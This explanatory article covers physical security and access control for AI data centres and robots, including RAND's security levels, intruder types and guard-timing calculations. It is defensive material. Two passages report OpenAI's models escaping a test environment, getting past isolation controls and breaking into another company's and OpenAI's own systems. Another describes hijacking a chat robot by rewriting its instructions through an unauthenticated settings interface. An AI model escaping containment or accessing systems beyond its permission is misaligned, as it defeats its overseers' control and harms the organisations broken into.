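# Physical security and access control for AI hardware and robots

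## What is protected, and from whom

Physical security and access control for AI hardware are the measures that stop unauthorised people from reaching the machines that run artificial intelligence or using them remotely. These measures include fences, locks, guards, badges, passwords, digital keys and the design of the chips. Both AI data centres and robots need this protection. An AI data centre is a building full of servers with specialised chips that train AI models and run them to answer users' requests. A robot here means a machine that senses and moves among people, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat, an assistant on a hospital ward or a humanoid in a factory.

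The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for data centres whose operators expect attacks by the most capable states, treats physical security as the foundation of its other protections. Written guidance is still fragmented. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computers and their networks but leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling plant and the staff to a separate effort, so an operator has to combine guidance from both.

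### What an intruder gains

A data centre's chips are the most obvious target, since a thief can carry them off and sell them. Theft of computing time is less visible because someone with a working login can run jobs at the owner's expense without removing any hardware.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are probably the more valuable target for a well-funded attacker. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's permission. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on data-centre protection, adds that a thief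 can remove the developer's safety training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding excludes leaks, though RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that no weights have been stolen, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

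Model weights take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing someone copying them out. Know-how is far smaller, and Thiergart points out that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some secrets can be passed on in a brief conversation or seen on a screen by a visitor, so locking the racks does not protect them.

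Secret keys are the cryptographic values with which a machine proves its identity or unlocks encrypted data. They are tiny, and a copied key gives the same access as the original. Robots hold them too. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree, and found encryption keys that every unit shared, so anyone who extracted them from one robot had them for all.

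An intruder who takes over a robot can also use its sensors and limbs. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots (2026)* stresses that such machines will have lasting sensory access to private spaces. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a case from early 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He extracted a digital token that should have proved ownership of one machine, but it worked for nearly 7,000 of them in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead. Unwanted access may also come from the supplier. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, and *The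 Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes similar constant connections.

An attacker who controls a robot's limbs can cause a different order of harm. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists collisions and physical injury among the dangers of a compromised robot. Computer security traditionally aims to keep data secret, correct and available. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) adds safety as a primary aim for robots, and *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) similarly treats physical safety as an extra objective for assistive robots that purely virtual assistants do not need.

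### Five kinds of intruder

RAND catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to military takeover. Sorting intruders by the access they start with is more useful for choosing controls, because that access determines which barriers they have already passed.

An outside thief starts with no access and has to get past every layer of security. The tools can be inexpensive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device.

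An attacker with a stolen credential starts with some of the owner's access. A credential is anything that a person or device presents to prove identity or permission, such as a badge, password, security key or digital certificate. A door reader cannot distinguish a thief using a badge from its owner. In a 2026 Thales report cited by Lichtenberg, 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks named credential theft as a technique. Thales sells security products, so its figure warrants some caution, but RAND's catalogue also lists compromised credentials as a separate category.

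An insider already has legitimate access and could misuse it. Insiders also know the systems, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes. They can be junior staff; the same report mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous software agents as insiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was investigating how its own systems had left a test environment and broken into another AI company, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026).

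A bystander is someone near a robot or machine who has no role in operating it. Most bystanders intend no harm, but a house guest, a student on a school's network or a visitor to a care home has an advantage over an outside thief because they are already nearby and often have the Wi-Fi password.

The last potential attacker is someone who handles the hardware before delivery, in a factory, warehouse or freight depot, and may have hours alone with it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers, including states, target servers, chips and networking gear to install backdoors (hidden ways in). For robots, *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describes an attacker with sustained physical access who inserts a device between the sensors and the onboard computer to read or alter what the robot perceives, without needing any software privileges. Such an attacker need not work in the supply chain, but a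 warehouse would provide the necessary access.

Outsiders can become insiders through bribery, extortion or the planting of job candidates, all of which are on RAND's list.

### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is requesting access, as when a border officer compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which designs protection for American nuclear sites, sorts proofs of identity into something you have, such as a badge, something you know, such as a PIN, and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Requiring several of these makes stealing any one of them less useful.

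Authorisation decides what that person or device may do. A hotel key card, for example, opens the guest's own room but not the one next door. The servers for Azdoufal's vacuum cleaner lacked this restriction. They accepted his token for other people's machines too, and because the token was genuine, stronger passwords would not have prevented this.

Some robots don't check the identity of people who change their settings. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot that converses through a language model. They first tried to make the model misbehave with eleven hand-written prompts, all of which failed. Then they changed the robot's written instructions through its settings interface, which required no credentials. Both attempts worked, one of them from another device on the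 same network, and the robot began answering in French and in Spanish. The team acknowledges that eleven prompts are a small sample, and networks that isolate wireless devices from one another would block the attack from the second device. Even so, a model's resistance to persuasion gives no protection when a stranger can rewrite its instructions.

Least privilege means granting only the access that a task needs. For example, a family gives its cleaner a front-door key but not the code to the safe. This limits the damage, on the assumption that some credential will be lost or stolen or some insider will misuse their access. It is less convenient, because people whose duties change must ask for new permissions, and it usually weakens because nobody removes old permissions.

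Revocation is the withdrawal of access already granted. When a customer reports a stolen bank card, the bank cancels it, and shops then refuse it even though the thief still has it. Revocation depends on someone noticing the loss and on every lock receiving the cancellation. A door reader using last week's list will still accept a stolen badge that was cancelled yesterday.

### Deter, detect, delay, respond

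Physical protection has to deal with people who break in as well as those who present credentials at the door. Security engineers divide the work of dealing with break-ins into four jobs. Deterrence means discouraging would-be intruders from trying. Detection means noticing an attempt and confirming that it is real. Delay means slowing the intruder with walls, doors and distance. Response means sending someone to stop the intrusion. The physical security standard of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions adds a fifth job, mitigation, which means limiting the consequences.

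Physical security should detect intruders before it delays them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Module 5*, training material for the protection of nuclear sites, counts an alarm as detection only once somebody has assessed it. Barriers that slow an intruder before then only deter, because no guards are on the way yet. Sandia states the resulting rule as an inequality: the guards' travel time to the target must be shorter than the delay remaining on the intruder's path at detection.

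Sensor placement can determine whether guards arrive in time, even when the walls and guards are the same. In a hypothetical case, an intruder needs six minutes to get through the outer doors and two more to empty a rack. Guards need one minute to assess an alarm and five to arrive. With a sensor on the outermost door, they arrive at minute six, two minutes before the intruder finishes. If the only sensor is on the rack, the alarm sounds at minute six and the guards arrive at minute twelve, four minutes too late.

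Arriving in time is half of the task. Oak Ridge defines the effectiveness of the whole system as a product:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Interruption means that the guards reach the intruder in time, and neutralisation means that they then defeat the intruder. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the system works 72% of the time. Thicker walls can give the guards more time to arrive, but will not make them more likely to win the encounter.

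This reasoning comes from the protection of nuclear material, which somebody has to carry out of the building, and it applies well to chips. Model weights can leave through a cable, so the delay has to be built into the network. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways. The reasoning barely works for a robot in a living room, because a bystander already within arm's reach faces no delay.

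### Why a robot needs different rules

An operator can keep almost everyone out of a server room, because few people have work there and a visitor wrongly refused entry loses only a few minutes. The main exception is the shared data centre. *Data hall risks for owners*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), warns that people unknown to a customer may have access to the hall that holds the customer's equipment. Even there, the operator knows who holds a badge.

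Designers of a robot that works in a hospital corridor have to assume that strangers will touch it, talk to it and stand in its way. They therefore need to restrict who can give it commands rather than who can approach it. Everyone nearby must still be able to stop the robot, because someone it has pinned against a wall can't be expected to log in first, but permission to restart it can be restricted. This means a prankster can halt a delivery robot, but that nuisance is worth accepting.

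A data centre can keep an operator at a screen all night, but few households would have anyone watching for a security alert. The Reachy robot also had no way to alert its owner when someone accessed its settings.

### One stolen badge

Suppose a thief steals a cooling engineer's badge on a train. Once the engineer reports the loss, the badge should be revoked and every reader should refuse it. If the engineer does not notice until the next morning, the thief can reach the entrance with a badge that still works. A second proof of identity, such as a PIN or a fingerprint, should then stop someone who has only the badge. The thief might instead follow an employee inside. An access control vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, is designed to prevent this.

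If someone else uses a cooling engineer's badge to get past the entrance, authorisation should confine them to the cooling plant. But if a manager once gave the engineer access to the server hall for a weekend's work and never revoked it, least privilege has failed and the site must rely on detection. NPSA advises data-centre customers to consider their own detection layers at hall, room or rack level. If a rack door opens at three in the morning with no maintenance booked, an operator can check the cameras, and the lock on the next rack gives guards time to arrive. Servers should require credentials separate from the badge, and encryption should make a stolen drive unreadable. If someone later compares the door records with the engineer's whereabouts, they will see that the badge was used while the engineer was at home.

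### One stolen phone

A thief may steal a phone that has the app for controlling a household robot. The phone's screen lock is the first control. If the phone was unlocked when stolen, the app will probably open without a password, so the system should check the user's identity again before allowing anything serious, such as live video or remote driving. This check must run on the robot or the company's servers, because a person who contacts the servers without the app can bypass a PIN screen that exists only in the app.

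Authorisation should then limit the thief to this one robot, which the servers for DJI's Romo vacuum failed to do. Storing less data centrally helps only partly. The news site DroneXL (2026) had welcomed DJI's decision to keep room maps on the vacuum, but acknowledged after the breach that this did not protect the live camera feed. If the thief starts to drive the robot, its built-in limits on speed and force should apply whatever commands the app sends, and anyone in the room should be able to press a stop button.

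The owner needs a way to sign in from another device and revoke the stolen phone's access. At a data centre, a security desk can take such a request at any hour. At home, the owner has to know that the function exists, and the company's servers have to end the thief's open session immediately, not when the old token expires.

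## Choosing how much protection to build

Adding a second proof of identity or a way to revoke a stolen phone's access costs little and suits almost any owner. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service can require a different building, different chips and a different way of working. An owner therefore has to decide which attackers to plan for before ordering walls or locks.

### RAND's five levels

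The usual scale for this decision comes from RAND (2024). It grades the protection of model weights from security level 1 (SL1) to 5 (SL5) by the strongest attacker each level should withstand. RAND describes those attackers by their people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centre |
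| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Guards, visitor logs, storage of weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Insider-threat programme, sweeps for hidden devices, approval of sensitive access by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on devices near the machines |
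| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND puts insiders at SL3, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million to spend, because stopping someone who already has access takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate. SL2 is therefore not designed to stop insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

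To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, asking them to rate from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible each of the 38 attack methods in its catalogue was for each class of attacker. They generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so SL4 and SL5 include measures that would look excessive to a company worried only about criminals.

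The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

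Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a company has SL4 guards but has forgotten a copy of its weights on a poorly protected server, the weights are only as secure as that server. A company can still reasonably set different targets for different assets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its research secrets because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

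The attackers' budgets may also be out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, a group with $1 million can now do some of what would have cost far more in 2024, and an owner who chose SL3 two years ago has less protection than SL3 was meant to provide.

### Which standards exist

RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks, but an owner who hires a builder or auditor needs something more exact. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train leading models. Its main finding was that none of those standards was designed for AI training.

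Conventional security inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre, but in a training cluster enormous amounts of data pass between the chips inside, often with no point where it can be inspected. Existing standards also do not adequately cover access to the systems that hold checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that engineers save so that they can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

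The Foundation recommends starting from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and writing an "overlay", a document that lists what to add or change for a particular setting. The Foundation's analysis covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so a shared cluster would need further adaptation.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of March 2026 is an overlay of this kind, written by a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI companies. It assumes the attacker in the bottom row of the table, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research.

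The draft is deliberately limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings, obtaining chips with the right protections and vetting staff. It contains 43 controls in ten families. A company that met all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards before it could claim SL5. The task force updated the text in June 2026 but kept the version number at 0.1. Some large questions remain unanswered, including whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If they cannot, training one model across several sites may be impractical.

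RAND does not appear to have published a finished standard for SL3, although more owners could use one at that level. Some version exists, because the programme for a NIST (2026) workshop on 22 July lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard".

NIST's own draft, SP 800-239, followed on 27 July. In it, Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats to the computing environment, meaning the systems for access, management, computation and storage. They leave the site, its power and cooling plant, its staff and the supply chain to other work. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and gives basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines. The comment period closed on 25 September, and NIST does not appear to have issued anything on AI data centres since.

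### What the leading companies have reached

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced which of RAND's levels it meets. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. It now recommends RAND-level security for the whole industry and no longer treats the higher levels as something it must reach alone.

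On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* described security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the most specific rating, a claim by two anonymous people familiar with the matter that both companies are at or just below SL3. The claim deserves some caution because RAND's benchmarks leave room for judgement, so two reviewers could rate the same company differently. If the claim is right, the companies can at best keep out most criminals, while states would have strong reason to steal their models.

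Whatever RAND level Anthropic's security had reached, the company has in effect said that it fell short of what its next model required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, listed several steps it had taken to slow down. One was to delay the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one lay behind the decision.

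OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models which broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and they got past controls meant to isolate them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, and insiders are among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

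Outside critics think the whole industry is behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* rates current best practice below SL5 and says AI will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. The Institute houses the task force writing the SL5 standard, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though RAND's 2024 assessment was similar.

### Should an owner build to the top level now?

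The main reason to start early is that construction and chip design take a long time. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Buyers have even less room to delay with chips, because manufacturers need years to develop new hardware protections and buyers have to ask for them before the design is final.

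Converting an ordinary data centre into a secure one may not work well at any price. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside", and describes a custom facility with fixed software and few people on site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a purpose-built SL5 facility of this sort, with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It is for running finished models, and researchers who change their code several times a day probably could not work in one.

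The most serious objection to strong protection is that it slows research. At SL4 and SL5, RAND expects companies to restrict researchers' travel and communication and to divide their work into isolated compartments. An SL5 operator would refuse to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that accepts such restrictions alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic gives this as its reason for wanting common rules.

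Amodei's delay also supports the other side. Anthropic lost those weeks partly because it was improving security just before a training run, and earlier preparation might have saved some of them. People outside the company can't tell how many, because the delay was also for alignment work.

Another objection is that the rules may not suit AI data centres. The SL5 draft takes its building requirements from American rules for rooms that hold classified information, and it says AI data centres may need an updated version. A company that builds to the current draft might have to rebuild later.

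A small calculation brings these points together. Let *c* be the extra cost of preparing a building now, *R* the cost of converting it later, and *D* the cost of the work that stops during the conversion. Let *p* be the chance that the owner will need the higher level, and *q* the chance that the early design will still fit the rules by then. Preparing early pays if

*c* < *p* × *q* × (*R* + *D*)

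In an invented example, *c* is $50 million, *R* is $300 million and *D* is $100 million. If the design is certain to fit, preparing early pays once the chance of needing it exceeds 12.5%. If the design has only an even chance of fitting, the threshold doubles to 25%. For a frontier laboratory, *D* could be much larger, which would lower the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the harm that stolen weights would do to everyone else. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest for that reason, and it wants governments to develop a standard that they could write into procurement and export rules.

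Defences against states can be worth the money even if a determined state will get in anyway, which some critics give as a reason not to build them. IAPS itself acknowledges that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems. But RAND estimates that the most capable countries can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year and a top-priority one only a handful of times. Defences that stop the first kind would therefore prevent most of the attempts even if they failed against the second. This is a good argument for SL4 and a weaker one for SL5.

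The middle course is to build the slow parts early and leave the daily restrictions off until they become necessary. The SL5 task force has adopted this approach, aiming to let a laboratory activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. RAND similarly advises finishing one level before paying for the next, while starting on the slowest items of the higher levels in parallel. This looks like the best option for a company whose models may soon interest a state. Its serious weakness is that nobody has tried the six-month switch, and activating SL5 does nothing about weights that have already been stolen.

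### A frontier laboratory

Suppose a laboratory is planning a new training site while its existing offices and servers are below SL3. Its unreleased weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and several states want them. The laboratory should bring its existing systems up to SL3 first, because criminals and insiders can already reach them and a more secure building in two years will not protect them now.

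The organization should reserve space at the new site for a weight enclave. This is an isolated part of the network, housed in one building, that contains the systems with direct access to model weights. The organization should also start negotiating with chip makers and setting up staff vetting now. The strictest rules need to apply only to the enclave, so most researchers can keep working elsewhere under lighter ones.

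This plan will probably fail through exceptions to its rules. For example, an engineer with a deadline copies a checkpoint to a more convenient server, a manager approves the copy, and six months later nobody remembers it is there. The laboratory can spot this by regularly comparing the copies of weights on its network with the list of approved copies. If the list of approved exceptions keeps growing, either the rules are too strict for the work or managers are approving exceptions too easily.

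### A university cluster

Suppose 300 researchers share a university's AI cluster. Many of them work with models that anyone can download, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a published model. The university can still lose computing time, chips, and confidential data such as patients' scans.

SL2 is a sensible base. RAND considers its measures ordinary good practice, and in a newer report it expects the equivalent level for research secrets to impose little burden. The university can also draw on NIST's security overlay for scientific supercomputers, a field it already knows. Tom Green of the University of Bristol spoke at the NIST workshop about applying a framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to an AI supercomputer. For a smaller team, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers steps for matching safeguards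 to each phase of an AI system's life.

SL2 does not address insiders, which matters when a cluster has 300 account holders. Students leave every summer, and if their accounts still work in October, anyone with the password can easily get in. Jobs running under the name of someone who has graduated are the obvious warning sign. If one research group wants to host a company's unreleased model, the university should put it on separate machines with SL3 controls or turn it down, because raising the whole cluster to SL3 would burden everyone else.

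### A warehouse with 40 robots

RAND's scale fits a warehouse least well, because it measures protection against the theft of model weights. A warehouse owner may not hold any valuable weights, and worries more about a robot driving into somebody. The likely attackers are a former employee whose login still works, or a criminal who stops the fleet and demands money to restart it.

The owner can still use SL2 as a checklist for accounts and networks, such as by keeping the robots off the visitors' Wi-Fi. The owner should spend first on protecting the server that directs the fleet, since one login there may command all 40 robots, while tampering with a robot by hand affects only that robot. It is also worth borrowing one measure from SL3, a second person's approval before anyone changes the software or speed limits of the entire fleet. Each robot's built-in limits on speed and force should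 hold even if both people make a mistake.

Some of the risk comes from the supplier. Before signing a contract, the owner should ask whether all units share the same encryption keys, as those of the Unitree humanoid did, and whether the warehouse can switch off the supplier's remote access. Once the robots are running, the owner should investigate any settings change that doesn't match scheduled maintenance and any robot movement outside shift hours.

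## Guarding the site and the server rooms

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military design handbook, recommends putting the most important assets at a central point inside the building, so that an intruder has to get through as many barriers as possible. In a data centre, these barriers are usually a fence, a lobby, a vestibule, the walls of the server hall, a cage and the rack.

### From the fence to the rack

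A fence hardly slows a fit adult. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), another American military design manual, allows 8 to 10 seconds for climbing one. The sensor on the fence is more useful than the fence itself, because an alarm there gives guards more time than an alarm anywhere further in. But wind and animals also set off these sensors, and guards who have checked several false alarms may ignore the next one. The alarm log will then show guards clearing alarms faster than anyone could have checked them. Guards also need to search vehicles at the gate, because an intruder in the back of a delivery van avoids the fence sensor.

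By day, the lobby delays almost nobody because its doors have to open for people with business there. A receptionist or guard can detect strangers only by checking each visitor against a list and an identity document. A confident person with a toolbox and a plausible story can sometimes talk their way past. Visitor records with no named host or no departure time suggest that the check has become a formality. At night, the locked entrance does delay intruders, and the manual gives one to two minutes as the time needed to break through a building's door, window or wall.

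Tailgating means walking in behind someone who has a valid badge. It works on ordinary doors because few employees want to shut a door on a colleague. A vestibule's interlocking doors make tailgating harder, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds sensors that detect a second person. The standard also requires multi-factor authentication, which should stop someone who comes alone with a cloned badge. Staff can still defeat the vestibule if, for example, a new rack doesn't fit between the doors and somebody switches off the interlock for the delivery, then forgets to switch it back on.

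Fire exits are a weak point because people inside must always be able to open them. A door propped open for a cigarette break does nothing to delay an intruder, and colleagues may silence its alarm because it keeps sounding. The US Intelligence Community's *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the building specification for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, requires closers that cannot hold a door open, and a round-the-clock alarm with a local sounder on every emergency exit. A door-open alarm at the same time every afternoon usually means that someone regularly props the door open.

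An intruder may get into a server hall by going over or under the wall instead of through the door. Data centres often run cables and cold air beneath a raised floor or above a suspended ceiling. If the wall stops at the ceiling tiles, someone in the next room can lift a tile and climb over. *UFC 4-133-01N*, a design manual for military buildings, warns that these spaces also provide concealment, and requires a removable inspection panel for every 400 square feet (37 square metres) of false ceiling or floor. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) require construction in these spaces to show visible signs of a break-in, which can be found only if someone lifts the panels and looks.

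Contractors are a different problem because they have a good reason to be in the hall. An unescorted cooling engineer is already past four barriers because the operator let them through. In addition to its two-person integrity rule, the SL5 draft requires a fully cleared employee to stay with every contractor and log what the contractor does. Escorting fails when one employee has to watch six electricians in three aisles. The operator should investigate if door records show a contractor and their escort in different rooms.

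A cage is a metal enclosure around a group of racks. *UFC 4-021-02NF* allows two to four minutes for an intruder to get through a hardened interior door, but wire mesh may not last that long. A contact switch on the cage door detects only the door opening, so an intruder who cuts the mesh or crawls under the raised floor will not trigger it.

The rack is the last barrier, but its lock may delay a thief only briefly, and manufacturers often ship racks that all open with the same key. Electronic rack locks are more useful for detection than for delay, because they record which credential opened which door. Those records can show that someone who is allowed into the hall opened a rack where they had no work. The locks don't help when technicians leave racks open between jobs, but a switch on each door can detect this.

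An expensive door in a plasterboard wall is mostly wasted money, because an intruder can go through the wall instead. *PPS Design* (2025), training material from the US National Nuclear Security Administration on protecting research reactors, recommends "balanced delay", meaning that every route should take an intruder about the same time.

### Whether an alarm comes in time

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) uses the name "timely detection" for Sandia's rule that guards must arrive before the intruder finishes. The critical detection point is the last place on the intruder's route where an alarm still gives guards enough time to do so. Sensors beyond that point can help investigators identify the intruder, but the site can't rely on them to bring guards in time.

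In a hypothetical data centre, a thief who has climbed the fence needs 40 seconds to walk to the building, 60 to break through the door, 90 to get into the cage and 180 to remove a server. The guards' response time includes checking that the alarm is real.

| Where the alarm sounds | Time the thief still needs | Guards take 300 seconds | Guards take 350 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 370 seconds | In time | In time |
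| Start of the attack on the door | 330 seconds | In time | Too late |
| Start of the attack on the cage | 270 seconds | Too late | Too late |

Suppose the fence and door sensors each detect 90% of intruders and fail independently. With a 300-second response, detection by either sensor is early enough, so the thief has to get past both unnoticed. That happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, which makes the chance of timely detection 99%. With a 350-second response, only the fence sensor detects the thief early enough, and the chance falls to 90%. The 50-second delay makes a failure to detect the thief in time ten times as likely, even though the sensors work as well as before.

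The owner could restore the 99% by making the cage take 30 seconds longer to get through, since an alarm at the building door would then leave 360 seconds. Adding 30 seconds to the walk from the fence would not help, because the thief finishes that walk before the door alarm sounds. The owner could also make the response faster. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* suggests putting a camera at the first point of detection, so that guards can assess the alarm without going there, or sending the full response force immediately instead of one guard to investigate.

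The 99% also depends on the sensors being independent. If they share a power supply or send their alarms through the same network switch, one fault can disable both.

Real guards do not take exactly 300 seconds every time. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a method from Sandia that allows for this and was simple enough to run on a programmable calculator. Its name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For each sensor along a route, the user multiplies four probabilities and then adds up the results:

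probability of interruption = sum over all sensors of (earlier sensors missed the intruder × this sensor detects the intruder × the alarm reaches the guards × the guards arrive in time)

The last probability comes from comparing the average response time with the average delay remaining, taking into account how much both vary. If the guards in the invented example average 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 60, about two-thirds of their responses take between four and six minutes. They then beat the thief 88% of the time after a fence alarm and 69% after a door alarm. Assuming that every alarm reaches them and the barriers' delays are fixed, the result is

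0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

The simple calculation gave 99%, so it was much too optimistic about a site with a margin of only 30 seconds at the door.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise about a saboteur at a reactor, shows the same effect. Its guards take an average of 146 seconds to respond, and the last useful alarm comes with 164 seconds left. Counting that alarm and all earlier ones as in time would give a success rate of about 78%, but the Sandia method gives 54%. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises the rate to 88%, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99%. Then adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence leaves it at 99%. An owner should run this calculation before buying more sensors, because the money may be better spent elsewhere.

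Whether guards arrive in time also depends on what the intruder wants. If someone needs only 20 seconds to pull out a drive or damage a cooling pipe, a fence alarm in the invented example leaves 210 seconds, so guards who take 300 will normally be too late wherever the alarm sounds. A thief carrying a heavy server also has to get it off the site, which gives guards more time if they cover the way out. In one theft in Sandia's exercise, the run off the site adds 140 seconds.

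The method examines one route at a time, so an analyst who overlooks the roof can still get an excellent score for the front door. The record for a later computer version, *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, therefore stresses identifying the most critical scenarios for each target. The delay figures are also shaky. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology*, by Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, criticises the traditional practice of adding up task times with little regard for uncertainty or for how stress slows people down. It also points out that analysts often assume unrealistically fast intruders, which makes a site look weaker than it is. These errors won't reliably cancel out, so the percentages are better for comparing two designs than for guaranteeing a level of safety.

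### Building a secure room

The SL5 draft puts all hardware on its protected network in specially built rooms called Red Zones. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an enclosure with no gaps, including around pipes and air ducts. The draft prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, in which case they must not open and must block radio signals and the view. It also requires access control vestibules at every entry and exit. The exit vestibules give guards a second chance to stop someone leaving with hardware.

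Ducts deserve particular attention in a data centre because cooling moves so much air. The Intelligence Community's building specification requires bars or grilles across openings larger than 96 square inches, roughly a square 25 centimetres across, unless one side measures less than six inches. It also requires walls that run from the true floor to the true ceiling. Under the Intelligence Community's 2010 standard, a badge reader is not enough to secure an empty room, and server halls can be empty for much of the night.

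No wireless devices are allowed in a Red Zone. Equipment has to use cables, and staff must remove or disable any wireless parts. The rule prevents a phone or a forgotten wireless card from making a connection through the walls. Technicians who are used to looking up manuals on their phones will find this inconvenient, so operators should provide wired terminals, or technicians will probably start bringing phones in again.

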